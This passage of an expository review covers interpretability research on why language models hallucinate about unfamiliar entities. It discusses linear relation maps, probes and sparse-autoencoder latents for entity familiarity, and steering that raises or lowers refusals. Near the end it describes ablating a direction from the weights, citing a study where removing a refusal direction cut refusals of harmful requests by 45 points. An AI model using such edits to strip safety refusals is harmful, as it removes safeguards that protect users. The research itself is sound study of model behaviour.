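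Experiments with small transformers lend some support to the first half of this idea. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, the researchers trained a model on artificial facts and found that a simple linear map could read each attribute from the entity's vector. They then froze the MLP, replaced all the facts with random new ones and wrote these into the entity vectors. The frozen MLP still retrieved many of the new attributes, so it had learned a general way of selecting an attribute from whatever vector it receives. It would presumably also return something for a vector with no facts in it.

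The second half of the idea needs more support, because a nonlinear network also returns an output for every input, and a base model always has a most probable next token. Hallucination depends on whether an answer scores higher than a refusal. In the example, Duncan's two scores are 2.5 apart and Brown's are only 0.1 apart, and a model could in principle decline when the gap is that small.

### SyntHal: the same questions about entities that do not exist

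Lu and colleagues tested their hypothesis with SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about made-up entities, 200 for each of 15 relations. They made the names by combining parts from lists, creating people such as Busu Bobaka, companies such as Dalete Systems and landmarks such as Tedoso Hall. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for the entities in only five questions, all about superheroes.

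The correct response to every question is a refusal, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination, even if the model hedges. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the replies, and its labels agreed with human ones on all 200 replies that the researchers checked. For each relation,

hallucination rate = hallucinations ÷ (hallucinations + refusals)

They measured linearity on real entities. For each relation, they fitted W and b to three quarters of the known pairs by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in W. They took s from a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the name, and o from a layer near the top, averaged over the tokens of the answer. On the remaining pairs they computed

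Δcos = average of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If s is at right angles to o and the map's output has a cosine of 0.8 with o, that pair contributes 0.8 to Δcos. Lu and colleagues give example Δcos values of 0.62 for a company's chief executive, 0.69 for a person's father, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.94 for a landmark's country.

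In all four instruction-tuned models, relations with a higher Δcos tended to have a higher hallucination rate. Across the 15 relations, the Pearson correlation r ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 in the latest version of the paper. The left half of the table below shows these results, which come from models instructed to answer with a single short phrase. The right half shows results for the same questions without that instruction.

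| Model | Hallucination rate, short phrase | r, short phrase | Hallucination rate, no instruction | r, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | −0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0.66 |

Asking for a short phrase evidently pushes models to answer. Without that instruction, Llama almost never invented an answer, so there were almost no hallucinations for linearity to predict. A third prompt told the models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The hallucination rate then fell to 3.9% in Mistral and to zero or nearly zero in the others, so a linear relation does not force a model to answer. However, Lu and colleagues used this prompt only on made-up entities, and it might also make models refuse many questions they could answer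 about real entities.

With 15 relations per model, the size of the correlation is uncertain. Resampling the relations gave a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.95 for Gemma and from 0.67 to 0.94 for Mistral. The correlation stayed positive in every model no matter which relation was left out.

The pattern also appeared in three other models. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, r was 0.81, which suggests that the pattern doesn't come from instruction tuning alone. However, the judge classed 34% of the base model's replies as refusals, and that class includes replies that are merely off topic, so this result should be read with care. For two larger instruction-tuned models, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) and Mistral Large (123 billion), r was 0.90 and 0.58. Mistral Large still answered about two thirds of the questions. All of these models are well behind the current frontier.

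*PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behaved much the same on a benchmark of nonexistent concepts as on rare real ones. This is some evidence that tests with made-up entities show how models treat real ones.

Lu and colleagues also looked at wrong answers about real entities. The more linear the relation, the more often a wrong answer was of the right type, such as a real but incorrect country, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For less linear relations, models more often invented a name. Asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one model replied "Salomon Menuhin", who does not seem to exist. When models did answer, they were also correct more often for linear relations, so linear structure may help with known entities but do harm with unknown ones.

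### Other explanations for the correlation

The relations compared in these results differ in more than linearity. A landmark's country is one of fewer than a hundred possibilities, and a few large countries account for many landmarks. Chief executives have almost nothing in common, so a question about who runs a company has no obvious default answer. A model might simply guess more readily when a guess has a fair chance of being right, regardless of how it stores the facts.

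Lu and colleagues tried to allow for this by pooling the results into 60 points, one for each model and relation, and fitting regressions that included Δcos and one of six sets of measures of how varied a relation's answers are. Δcos remained a significant predictor with five of the six sets. The exception was the effective number of answers, which counts five equally common answers as five but gives a lower number if one of them dominates. This number and differences between models together explained 61% of the variance in the hallucination rate. Adding Δcos raised the figure to 65%, but the effect of Δcos was not significant (p = 0.09).

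The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the 60 points come from only 15 relations. But having few possible answers may be part of what makes a relation linear, as Hernandez and colleagues suggested. If so, the regression would remove some of the effect it is meant to measure.

Another problem is that Δcos can be high even if the map learned nothing about individual entities. Suppose the vectors for two countries are (10, 1) and (10, −1). A map with W = 0 and b = (10, 0) gives the same output for every landmark, but that output has a cosine of 0.995 with both countries. Δcos compares the map with leaving s unchanged, so it increases when the map finds the region where countries lie, not only when it picks the right country.

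Two results suggest that the link between linearity and hallucination may come mainly from the shared offset towards plausible answers. That would fit the example of Wilson Brown, but it would make "linearity" a misleading name for the cause. The constellation relation has a Δcos of 0.92 in the example from Lu and colleagues, yet it was one of the worse relations in GPT-J, with a causality of 27%. And when Lu and colleagues replaced W with the identity matrix, so that the map adds the same vector to every entity, the correlations with hallucination hardly changed, ranging from 0.57 to 0.81.

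However, Lu and colleagues also computed a version of faithfulness, and Δcos correlated with it at 0.86 to 0.90 across 28 relations. Their maps matched the model's first token in 53–56% of cases, compared with 20% for always giving the most common answer, so on the whole the maps do distinguish between entities.

Another possibility is that models guess from the name. *E-BERT* (2019) showed that BERT, an early language model, tended to name a native language that suited the sound of a person's name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may be recalling where the author was born or only guessing from a name that looks Swedish. Country and language are the kind of coarse property that Christ and colleagues found linear maps extract, so relations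 that are easy to guess from a name may also be the ones that look linear.

In SyntHal, Lu and colleagues removed name parts with strong associations and left out the native-language relation. They also had Gemini rate how realistic, fictional or nonsensical each name looked, and the correlation remained between 0.67 and 0.70 after controlling for each rating. These ratings do not measure whether a name suggests a particular answer.

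Refusals may also depend on the topic. A model can refuse to name an unknown private person's father on grounds of privacy, and the judge counts this the same as a refusal for lack of knowledge. Privacy is unlikely to prompt a refusal when the question is about a star's constellation. The best evidence against this explanation is the result for the base model, which had no training in refusal.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

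The most direct test would be to apply each map to the vectors of the made-up entities, which Lu and colleagues did not do. If a model places Tedoso Hall in the United States and the map gives Brazil, the map explains that answer poorly. Over thousands of invented answers, researchers could compare the map with two simpler predictors: the most common answer for the relation, and the answer that the name suggests. *E-BERT* offers a way to get the second, by asking the model in which language the first name or surname is common. Lu's hypothesis requires the map to predict individual answers better than either predictor.

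An intervention would be stronger evidence. Researchers could remove the components that W uses from a made-up entity's vector and, as a control, remove the same number of random components. If the model falls back on a default, its answer should stay the same, because b does not depend on the entity. If W turns faint traces in the vector into an answer, the model should change its answer or refuse, and this should happen more in linear relations. Hints from the name may pass through the same components, so the test would need names that suggest no answer.

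Saynova and colleagues also found that exact recall relied on MLPs in the middle layers, whereas guesses and name-based shortcuts relied on late MLPs at the last position. Activation patching could show which of these MLPs invented answers rely on in linear relations.

The cleanest design would train two small models from scratch on the same artificial facts, with random names and equally common answers. One model could adjust its entity vectors during training and so build the linear structure seen in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. The other would keep its initial entity vectors fixed at random values, so it would have to store the facts elsewhere. Both would learn to answer "unknown" for some names without facts. If the first model then invented more answers for new names than the second, neither hints from the names nor the number of possible answers could explain the difference.

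## Signals that a model recognises an entity

A model that gives a country when asked where an invented landmark is may still process the invented name differently from a familiar one. Researchers look for this difference in the model's vectors before it starts to answer. Some use the vector at the entity token, while others use the one at the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has also processed the relation the question asks about.

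The token position where a signal is read limits what the signal can represent. In "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", the relation comes after the name, so the vector at "Men" is the same whether the prompt continues with the director or the year of release. A signal at that position can describe the film as a whole, but it can't depend on which attribute follows.

### Estimating how much a model knows about an entity

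Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how well a model would answer questions about an entity from the name alone. They gave the model the words "This document describes", followed by the name, and took the vectors at the entity token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up. They rescaled each number to lie between 0 and 1, averaged the three vectors into a single vector z, and fitted a probe called KEEN:

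score = σ(θ · z)

Here θ is a list of weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting θ minimises the squared error between the scores and the fraction of questions the model answers correctly.

They used 3,472 entities with about five questions each. For example, Pythia 12B answered twelve questions about George Washington with an accuracy of 0.67, so the probe should output 0.67 for his name. In a second task, the target was the share of correct claims in a biography the model wrote, which was 0.74 for Washington. They tested the probes on entities that were not used to fit them.

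Across six models, the scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. For biographies, the correlation was 0.77 in Pythia 12B and 0.66 in Vicuna 13B. A probe fitted only on the questions also predicted the accuracy of biographies, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, so its predictions did not rely only on the format of the questions.

A correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, but some of that is noise in the target. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its measured accuracy on five independent questions would typically differ from that by about 20 percentage points by chance.

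Gottesman and Geva also fitted a version of the probe to the tokens that the vector at the entity token promotes. The tokens that raised the score were mostly meaningful words, such as "Senator" and "Quantum", while those that lowered it were often numbers, abbreviations and word fragments. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the vectors of little-known entities encode less content. This fits the account of recall in which early MLPs add facts to a familiar name but not to an unfamiliar one.

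KEEN gives one number for the whole entity. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon without showing that the model can't name the military academy he attended.

### Predicting whether a model can recall one fact

Partial knowledge of this kind is common. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on 3,669 players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of them, the model could recall at least one attribute but not another, so a single label of "known" or "unknown" would be wrong for at least one fact about each.

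They therefore fitted linear probes to individual facts, using the vector at the end of a prompt such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They labelled each fact by how the model ranked the correct answer's tokens within its vocabulary. They called a fact known if more of those tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and forgotten if the reverse was true. Gemma 2 2B had 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts.

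The probes were right about 82% of the time on new facts, compared with 51% for a random baseline. Their AUROC was 0.90, the same as in Gemma 2 9B. In the smaller model, accuracy levelled off at about the fifth layer and dipped slightly in the last three.

However, the top 500 is a lenient standard. If the model ranks "Christopher" 300th, the fact may count as known even though the model would almost certainly give another answer. The probe predicts whether the correct answer is among the plausible ones, which is weaker than predicting that the model will give it.

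The probe might also learn which relations are easy. There are few common film genres, so the right one could rank in the top 500 even for a film that wasn't in the model's training data. Tamoyan and colleagues dropped prompt wordings and attributes, such as the coordinates of cities, that created obvious shortcuts. But comparing the probe with a random baseline doesn't measure how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the relation alone.

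They then tested the same probes on altered prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 80.2% |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 79.7% |
| Unrelated sentence in front | 79.1% |
| Same request in front, worded as a question | 75.6% |
| Facts about other entities in front | 75.3% |
| Other facts about the same entity in front | 65.0% |

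Other facts about the same entity do a lot of harm, while punctuation and irrelevant text do little. This matters because a conversation about a film often mentions several facts about it before the user asks for another.

Tamoyan and colleagues also report that the signal grows with model size in the Pythia family, but this depends on how one measures it:

| Model | Random baseline | Probe accuracy | Gain (points) | AUROC |
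|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80.3% | 83.1% | 2.8 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 74.6% | 82.7% | 8.1 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 12B | 67.4% | 79.4% | 12.0 | 0.85 |

The gain over the baseline grows with model size because the baseline falls, not because accuracy rises. Larger models know more of the facts, so the two classes become more equal in size and guessing becomes less accurate. AUROC does not depend on this balance, and it is nearly constant from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. The signal is almost absent from the smallest model, but these results don't show that it gets stronger beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

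The signal also appears early in training. In checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, probe accuracy started at the baseline, rose quickly and then levelled off. Accuracy on new facts was highest in the upper layers.

### Finding latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues searched for a suitable direction among the latents of existing sparse autoencoders instead of fitting a probe. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection with sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Its developers trained the autoencoders on the base models' vectors for ordinary text.

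Each latent in Gemma Scope has a learned threshold. Below it, the activation is exactly zero, so one can count how often a latent is active. The search used the labels described earlier: at least two attributes right for a known entity, none for an unknown one. Ferrando and colleagues put half of the entities in a training set, 10% in a validation set and 40% in a test set, and then proceeded as follows:

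1. They ran the base model on prompts about the entities and recorded the activation of every latent at the entity token, in every layer.
2. For each latent, they computed f_known, the share of known entities for which it was active, and f_unknown, the same share for unknown entities.
3. They subtracted one from the other to get a separation score, s = f_known − f_unknown. To find latents for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction.
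4. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and kept the lowest of the four scores.
5. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.
6. From the rest, they picked the latent with the highest minimum score.

Suppose latent A is active for 400 of 500 known players and 50 of 500 unknown ones. Then f_known is 0.80, f_unknown is 0.10, and the latent's separation score for players is 0.70. The table gives invented scores for this latent and two others.

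| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Minimum | Active on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.4% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 8.0% |

The procedure selects latent B. Latent A has a higher average than B, but it hardly separates known from unknown cities, so it may respond to fame in sport and entertainment. Latent C has the highest minimum, but it is active on too many random tokens to be specific to entities.

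In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best latents rose through the lower layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then stayed roughly level. The latents that scored highest across all four entity types were also in the middle layers. The procedure selected a known-entity latent in layer 13, which is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-entity latent in layer 15, which is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

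Che and Li tested these two latents on 800 entities from the original test set. The known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. Given one known and one unknown entity, the unknown-entity latent ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used a separate collection of sparse autoencoders called Llama Scope. The most general latents were again in the middle layers. They then ran the selected latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

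| Share of the new songs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" latent active | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| "Unknown" latent active | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference was in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B did not activate for 47% of songs that the model should not know. The researchers acknowledge that some titles may also belong to older songs or may have appeared in the training data before release. In this test, an inactive known-entity latent was a better sign of an unfamiliar song than an active unknown-entity latent. These figures don't measure how often the known-entity latent fails to activate for familiar songs, so a system that declined whenever it was inactive could still refuse many questions about them.

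### A latent that predicts wrong answers

Recognition latents are little help when the model knows an entity but not the attribute asked about. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for latents that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They used Gemma 2B IT, an instruction-tuned model from the generation before Gemma 2, because Gemma Scope has no sparse autoencoders for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

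The study removed all refusals and sorted the remaining answers into correct and wrong. It left out basketball players because the model refused nearly every question about them. It examined the model's vector at a token that the chat format inserts between the question and the answer, since the vector there can reflect both the entity and the relation.

A latent for uncertainty may be slightly active even when the model answers correctly, so the researchers compared the strength of the activations, not how often they occurred. For each latent, they computed a t-statistic:

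t = (mean activation before correct answers − mean activation before wrong answers) ÷ standard error of the difference

As before, they chose the latent that scored highest on its worst entity type. It separated correct from wrong answers on the test set with an AUROC of 0.732. They found a similar separation in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

On ordinary web text, the latent is active in sentences about, for example, a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a patient whose condition the hospital did not disclose. It seems to represent missing information in general, including information that other people lack, and not just gaps in the model's own knowledge. That makes it a plausible source for "I don't know".

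Wrong answers are also presumably more common for unknown entities, so part of the 0.732 may come from familiarity with the name. Testing the latent only on questions about known entities would measure the rest, because recognising the name there doesn't reveal whether the model has the attribute.

### Real and invented entities across subjects

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, looked for a signal that holds across very different subjects. They wrote 1,510 prompts in eight categories, including celebrities, airports, proteins, medical questions and legal questions. Each category had a balanced mix of real entities and invented ones, such as the protein "Chlorokinase". They used a search engine to check that the invented names returned no major results.

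They took the vector from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B just before it generated each answer. They reduced each vector to two numbers with sparse principal component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary most while using only some of the vector's entries. This step ignores the labels that mark entities as real or invented. They then trained a simple classifier on the two numbers to separate real entities from invented ones.

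A classifier trained only on celebrities was right on 96% of the prompts in the other seven categories. One trained on proteins reached 94%, but one trained on medical prompts reached only 51%, which is close to guessing. The medical prompts contain the signal, since the celebrity classifier was right on 91.5% of them. The medical classifier probably failed because the medical prompts varied more in other respects, so the two directions captured that variation instead.

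The researchers repeated the experiment with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and with Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. The Qwen models gave similar results, but in Falcon-Mamba only the direction from the protein prompts transferred well.

The labels for the "confabulation" signal only record whether an entity is real or invented, not whether Llama made up an answer about it. Llama described the function of Chlorokinase, an invented entity, at length, but when asked about an invented film called "Echoes of a Silent Moon", it replied that there was no evidence of such a film. A classifier that puts both prompts in the same group detects invented entities, whether or not the model makes up an answer about them.

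In a control experiment to clarify what the classifier responds to, Ardoin and colleagues kept the celebrity names but changed the question, retrained the classifier, and tested it on the original prompts from the other categories.

| Question about the celebrity | Accuracy on other categories |
|---|---|
| Short biography | 94.2% |
| Date of birth | 93.9% |
| Something about the person | 89.6% |
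| Name written in reverse | 71.2% |
| Last letter of the name | 50.3% |
| Whether the name rhymes with "Morning" | 47.8% |

The signal at the end of the prompt therefore depends on what the user asks for as well as the name. Ardoin and colleagues conclude that their method captures the model's reaction to a request for facts, not simply whether the model knows the entity. But when the question is about letters, the vector may still encode familiarity, but not along the two directions in which the vectors vary most. A probe trained on the full vector with labelled examples could distinguish between these explanations.

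### Sparse autoencoders compared with plain probes

The evidence gives little reason to prefer sparse autoencoders to linear probes if the aim is only to detect unknown entities. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports an AUROC of 0.814 for the best sparse autoencoder latent in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.887 for a linear probe, a difference within the margin of error. Tamoyan and colleagues found that latents and probes followed a similar pattern across the layers of Gemma 2, and used probes for the rest of their study because sparse autoencoders take a lot of resources to train.

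A probe has an advantage in accuracy because it can combine every number in the vector to fit the labels, but for the same reason it can also fit any accidental difference between the two groups. Selecting a latent also uses labels, and with many candidates a few will score well by luck, so a selected latent needs a separate test set as much as a probe does.

Latents are easier to interpret than probes because researchers can search ordinary text for everything else that activates them. Ferrando and colleagues learned this way that their uncertainty latent also responds to undisclosed information. Researchers can run a probe on ordinary text too, but its output is harder to interpret when the input differs from the kind it was fitted to. With either method, a direction that detects unknown entities well may not steer the model's behaviour well. Che and Li cite work by Galeone and colleagues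 (2026) in which the directions for detecting invented entities and for steering refusal were distinct.

### What the signals measure

An entity that a model knows well usually has a common name, appears often in the training text and has many facts associated with it. A signal that separates known from unknown entities could be tracking any of these properties.

**The wording of the prompt.** *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested whether probes for correct answers do better than classifiers that never see the model's vectors. These classifiers used the words of each question, simple features of its text, its subject and a label for its expected difficulty. The 784 questions covered science, history, culture and cinema. Some were obscure but had answers that were probably in the training data, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

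For Qwen3 1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers, which is within the variation between test runs. Restricting the test to the 153 obscure questions removes much of the difference in popularity, and on those questions the probe was 2.5 points less accurate. The sample is small, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

In contrast, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points more accurate than the best text classifier on two other sets of questions. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This training might have strengthened the signal, but the models differ in many other ways. High probe accuracy in one model is weak evidence about another, and even for a single model it is hard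 to interpret without comparing the probe with a text classifier.

Some of the signal may come from the look of the name, because invented names can look invented. This is a particular concern for Ardoin and colleagues, who used language models to produce some of their entity names. Ferrando and colleagues reduce the problem by using real entities from Wikidata as the unknown ones in their search, although obscure players may still have less common names than famous ones. Their example "Turquoise Submarine" consists of ordinary words, so odd spelling cannot explain all of the response. The new songs also suggest this, but training a classifier on the letters of the names would test it more systematically.

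Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether their latents respond to how predictable a token is. The last token of a famous name is easy to predict from the ones before it, as "Jordan" is after "Michael". On a large sample of web text, they found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and the probability the model gave the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent.

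This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the known-entity latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as simply on or off, the correlation is

r = d × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which the latent is active and d is how much more predictable those tokens are than the rest, in standard deviations. With p = 0.006, the square root is 0.077. Even if d were a full standard deviation, the correlation would be only 0.077. The observed 0.067 corresponds to a d of about 0.87, which is a large difference. The known-entity latent may therefore respond mostly to predictable tokens, as one would expect if it marks the ends of familiar names.

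The zero correlation for the unknown-entity latent is better evidence against the idea, although the researchers say the latent tends to be active on tokens that are somewhat less predictable than average. A fairer test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

**Frequency in the training text.** Gottesman and Geva measured an entity's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, which correlated with a model's accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, about half as strongly as KEEN did. But they used raw view counts, and a few pages get vastly more views than the rest, which weakens a linear correlation. The logarithm of views might have correlated more strongly. Page views are also a rough guide to how often an entity appears in the training text. For models with public training data, such as OLMo, researchers could count the mentions directly.

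They also tested whether teaching a model about an entity raises the entity's score. For each of 20 entities, they trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity alone, without refitting the probe. On average, accuracy on questions about the entity rose by 0.16 and the entity's score rose by 0.18. The score therefore depends on the model's training and not just on a fixed property of the name. However, the extra training increased both the model's exposure to the name and its knowledge of the facts, so this result can't separate their effects.

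The 256 entities that were not the subject of the extra training are more informative. The model's accuracy on them fell, while their scores stayed about the same. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the facts were still in the vectors but the model could no longer retrieve them. The scores would also have stayed about the same if they measured familiarity.

Che and Li found that the known-entity latent is more active for an entity's common name than for a rare alias. Both names refer to the same entity, so the latent can't simply measure how many facts the model has stored about it. The model also answers more accurately when the prompt uses the common name, so the latent could reflect either how familiar the name is or how well the model can retrieve the stored facts from it.

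A signal at the entity token can't show whether the model knows the requested attribute when the relation comes later in the sentence. It could in a question like "Who directed 12 Angry Men?", where the relation comes first, but Ferrando and colleagues selected their latents using labels for whole entities. The probes for single facts and the uncertainty latent are better candidates because they use activations from the end of the prompt. Researchers could test them on pairs of questions about the same entity, one that the model can answer and one that it can't, to control for familiarity with the name. Comparing only questions with the same relation across entities would control for the relation's difficulty.

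## How directions from the base model change refusal after instruction tuning

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents for known and unknown entities in the base version of Gemma 2, which had no training in refusing. They then steered the instruction-tuned version with the directions of those latents, which changed how often it declined to answer. They concluded that instruction tuning had probably repurposed a recognition mechanism that the model had learned in pretraining.

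Instruction tuning might reuse a direction from the base model because building a new detector would presumably take larger changes to the weights. For example, if the tuning data contain refusals to questions about obscure players and answers to questions about famous ones, training has to raise the probability of "Unfortunately" for Wilson Brown but not for LeBron James. If a direction in the residual stream already separates the two names, training only has to adjust the later weights that read from that direction.

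Under this reuse hypothesis, the signal exists before tuning, and tuning connects it to refusal. The experiments are strong evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second. They also can't rule out the separate possibility that tuning creates features the base model lacks, because nothing in training a sparse autoencoder on the base model's vectors would make it include directions that only the tuned model uses.

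### Steering with the base model's latents

Ferrando and colleagues turned their sentence completions into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and took 100 questions about unknown entities from the test set. They steered at the entity token and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction. They used separate validation questions to choose values of the steering strength, α, from 400 to 550, about twice the length of the vectors they were changing.

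Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused some questions about every type of entity. Adding the unknown-entity latent made it refuse nearly all the questions, and also made it refuse one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength to measure how much adding any latent at that strength changes the number of refusals.

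Che and Li repeated the experiment with the unknown-entity latent on 400 questions, using α = 400. The share of abstentions rose from 33% to 79%, and it increased for every type of entity. They had a language model sort the replies instead of searching for stock phrases, which may be one reason why steering did not produce near-total refusal. Values of α within the latent's natural range hardly changed the share of abstentions.

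Ferrando and colleagues also show how a single reply changes as α increases, using a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to Gemma 2 2B.

| α | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | The model has no access to real-time information, including personal details |
| 400 | It could not find any information about a player of that name |
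| 500 | The user probably means Leo Barnhorst, a professional soccer player |
| 600 | It is unable to give details about the player's birthplace |
| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | The user probably means "Leo Barnhart", a professional soccer player |
| 1,100 | It associates "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |
| 1,200 | A word fragment, then a stock refusal |

The first refusal comes at about half the strength used in the main experiment. At a strength of 500, which is within that experiment's range, the model gives the player the wrong sport, and from 800 it also gets his name wrong. One example can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that strong steering damages the information about who the player is, as well as making him seem unfamiliar. This damage could itself cause refusals, because the model may say it can't find a player whose name it can no longer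 identify. Steering with random latents partly controls for this, since it should damage the name too, though not necessarily to the same extent.

### Removing the direction from the model

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the opposite change, in which the model can no longer use the unknown-entity direction. They used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied how chat models decline harmful requests. It edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If a component would have written the vector w, the edited component writes

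w_new = w − (w · d)d

where d is the direction to remove, with length one. For w = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this vector with d is zero. No component can then move the residual stream along d, at any layer or position.

The edited Gemma 2 2B refused far fewer questions about unknown entities. In one respect this is better evidence for the reuse hypothesis than steering, because removing the direction reduces the refusals the model produces on its own, while steering shows that the direction *can* cause refusals.

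However, the edit covers much more than the entity token. It also removes the part of any other feature that overlaps with d, including features the model uses later, when it starts to compose a refusal. An edit's scope can matter a great deal. Che and Li found that removing a refusal direction at every layer and position lowered refusals of harmful requests by 45 percentage points, while setting it to zero at one layer and token lowered them by only 5. The random latents in Ferrando's experiment were a control for steering, so they don't show how much removing an arbitrary direction from the model's weights would reduce refusals.

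### Results in other models

The same experiments gave similar but weaker results in Gemma 2 9B. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B already refused most questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so Ferrando and colleagues added questions about known entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Llama refuse more often, and removing the latent's direction made it refuse less often. Steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

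Steering strongly affected refusal in a newer model, both raising and lowering it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B with questions in Polish about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. The familiarity direction was the difference between the mean vector for the famous athletes and the mean vector for all the others, at layer 30. Steering away from familiarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards it lowered refusals about the others from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently invented biographies instead.

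These pushes were much smaller than Ferrando's relative to the vectors' length. Brzezinka scaled each push by the vector's length divided by √3,840, so the settings of 24 and 8 that gave these results were about 39% and 13% of that length. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced a refusal and mostly garbled the text. But Brzezinka steered at every position, including while the model wrote its answer, and used the same athletes to compute the direction and to test it.

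The direction also came from the tuned model, so the result shows that familiarity can control refusal in Gemma 4, but not that pretraining built the signal. Brzezinka's direction may have suppressed refusals so much better than the known-entity latent partly because a difference between means includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, while a latent is a single dictionary entry.

### Weaker attention to the entity

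Ferrando and colleagues propose that the recognition directions act on recall by changing how strongly later attention heads attend to the entity. A head computes a query vector q at the position that is looking for information and a key vector k at each position it could read from. The score for a position is q · k divided by a constant, and the head's attention to that position is

attention = e^(score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all positions

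The key at the entity token depends on the residual stream at that token, so adding a direction to the residual stream changes the key and therefore the attention score.

In the earlier example of *12 Angry Men*, the heads that read from the film give "Lumet" a lead of 3 in logits over "Hitchcock". Suppose the entity token has an attention score of 2 and gets half of these heads' attention. If steering lowers the score to 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the token's share of attention falls to 12%. The lead then falls from 3 to about 0.7, so "Lumet" goes from 20 times as probable as "Hitchcock" to only twice as probable.

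To test this, the researchers steered at the entity token and measured attention to it from the last position. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased attention to unknown ones. The effect was strongest in the heads that extract attributes. They then compared each latent with ten random latents on 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

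| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity latent did better, with 9 of 10.

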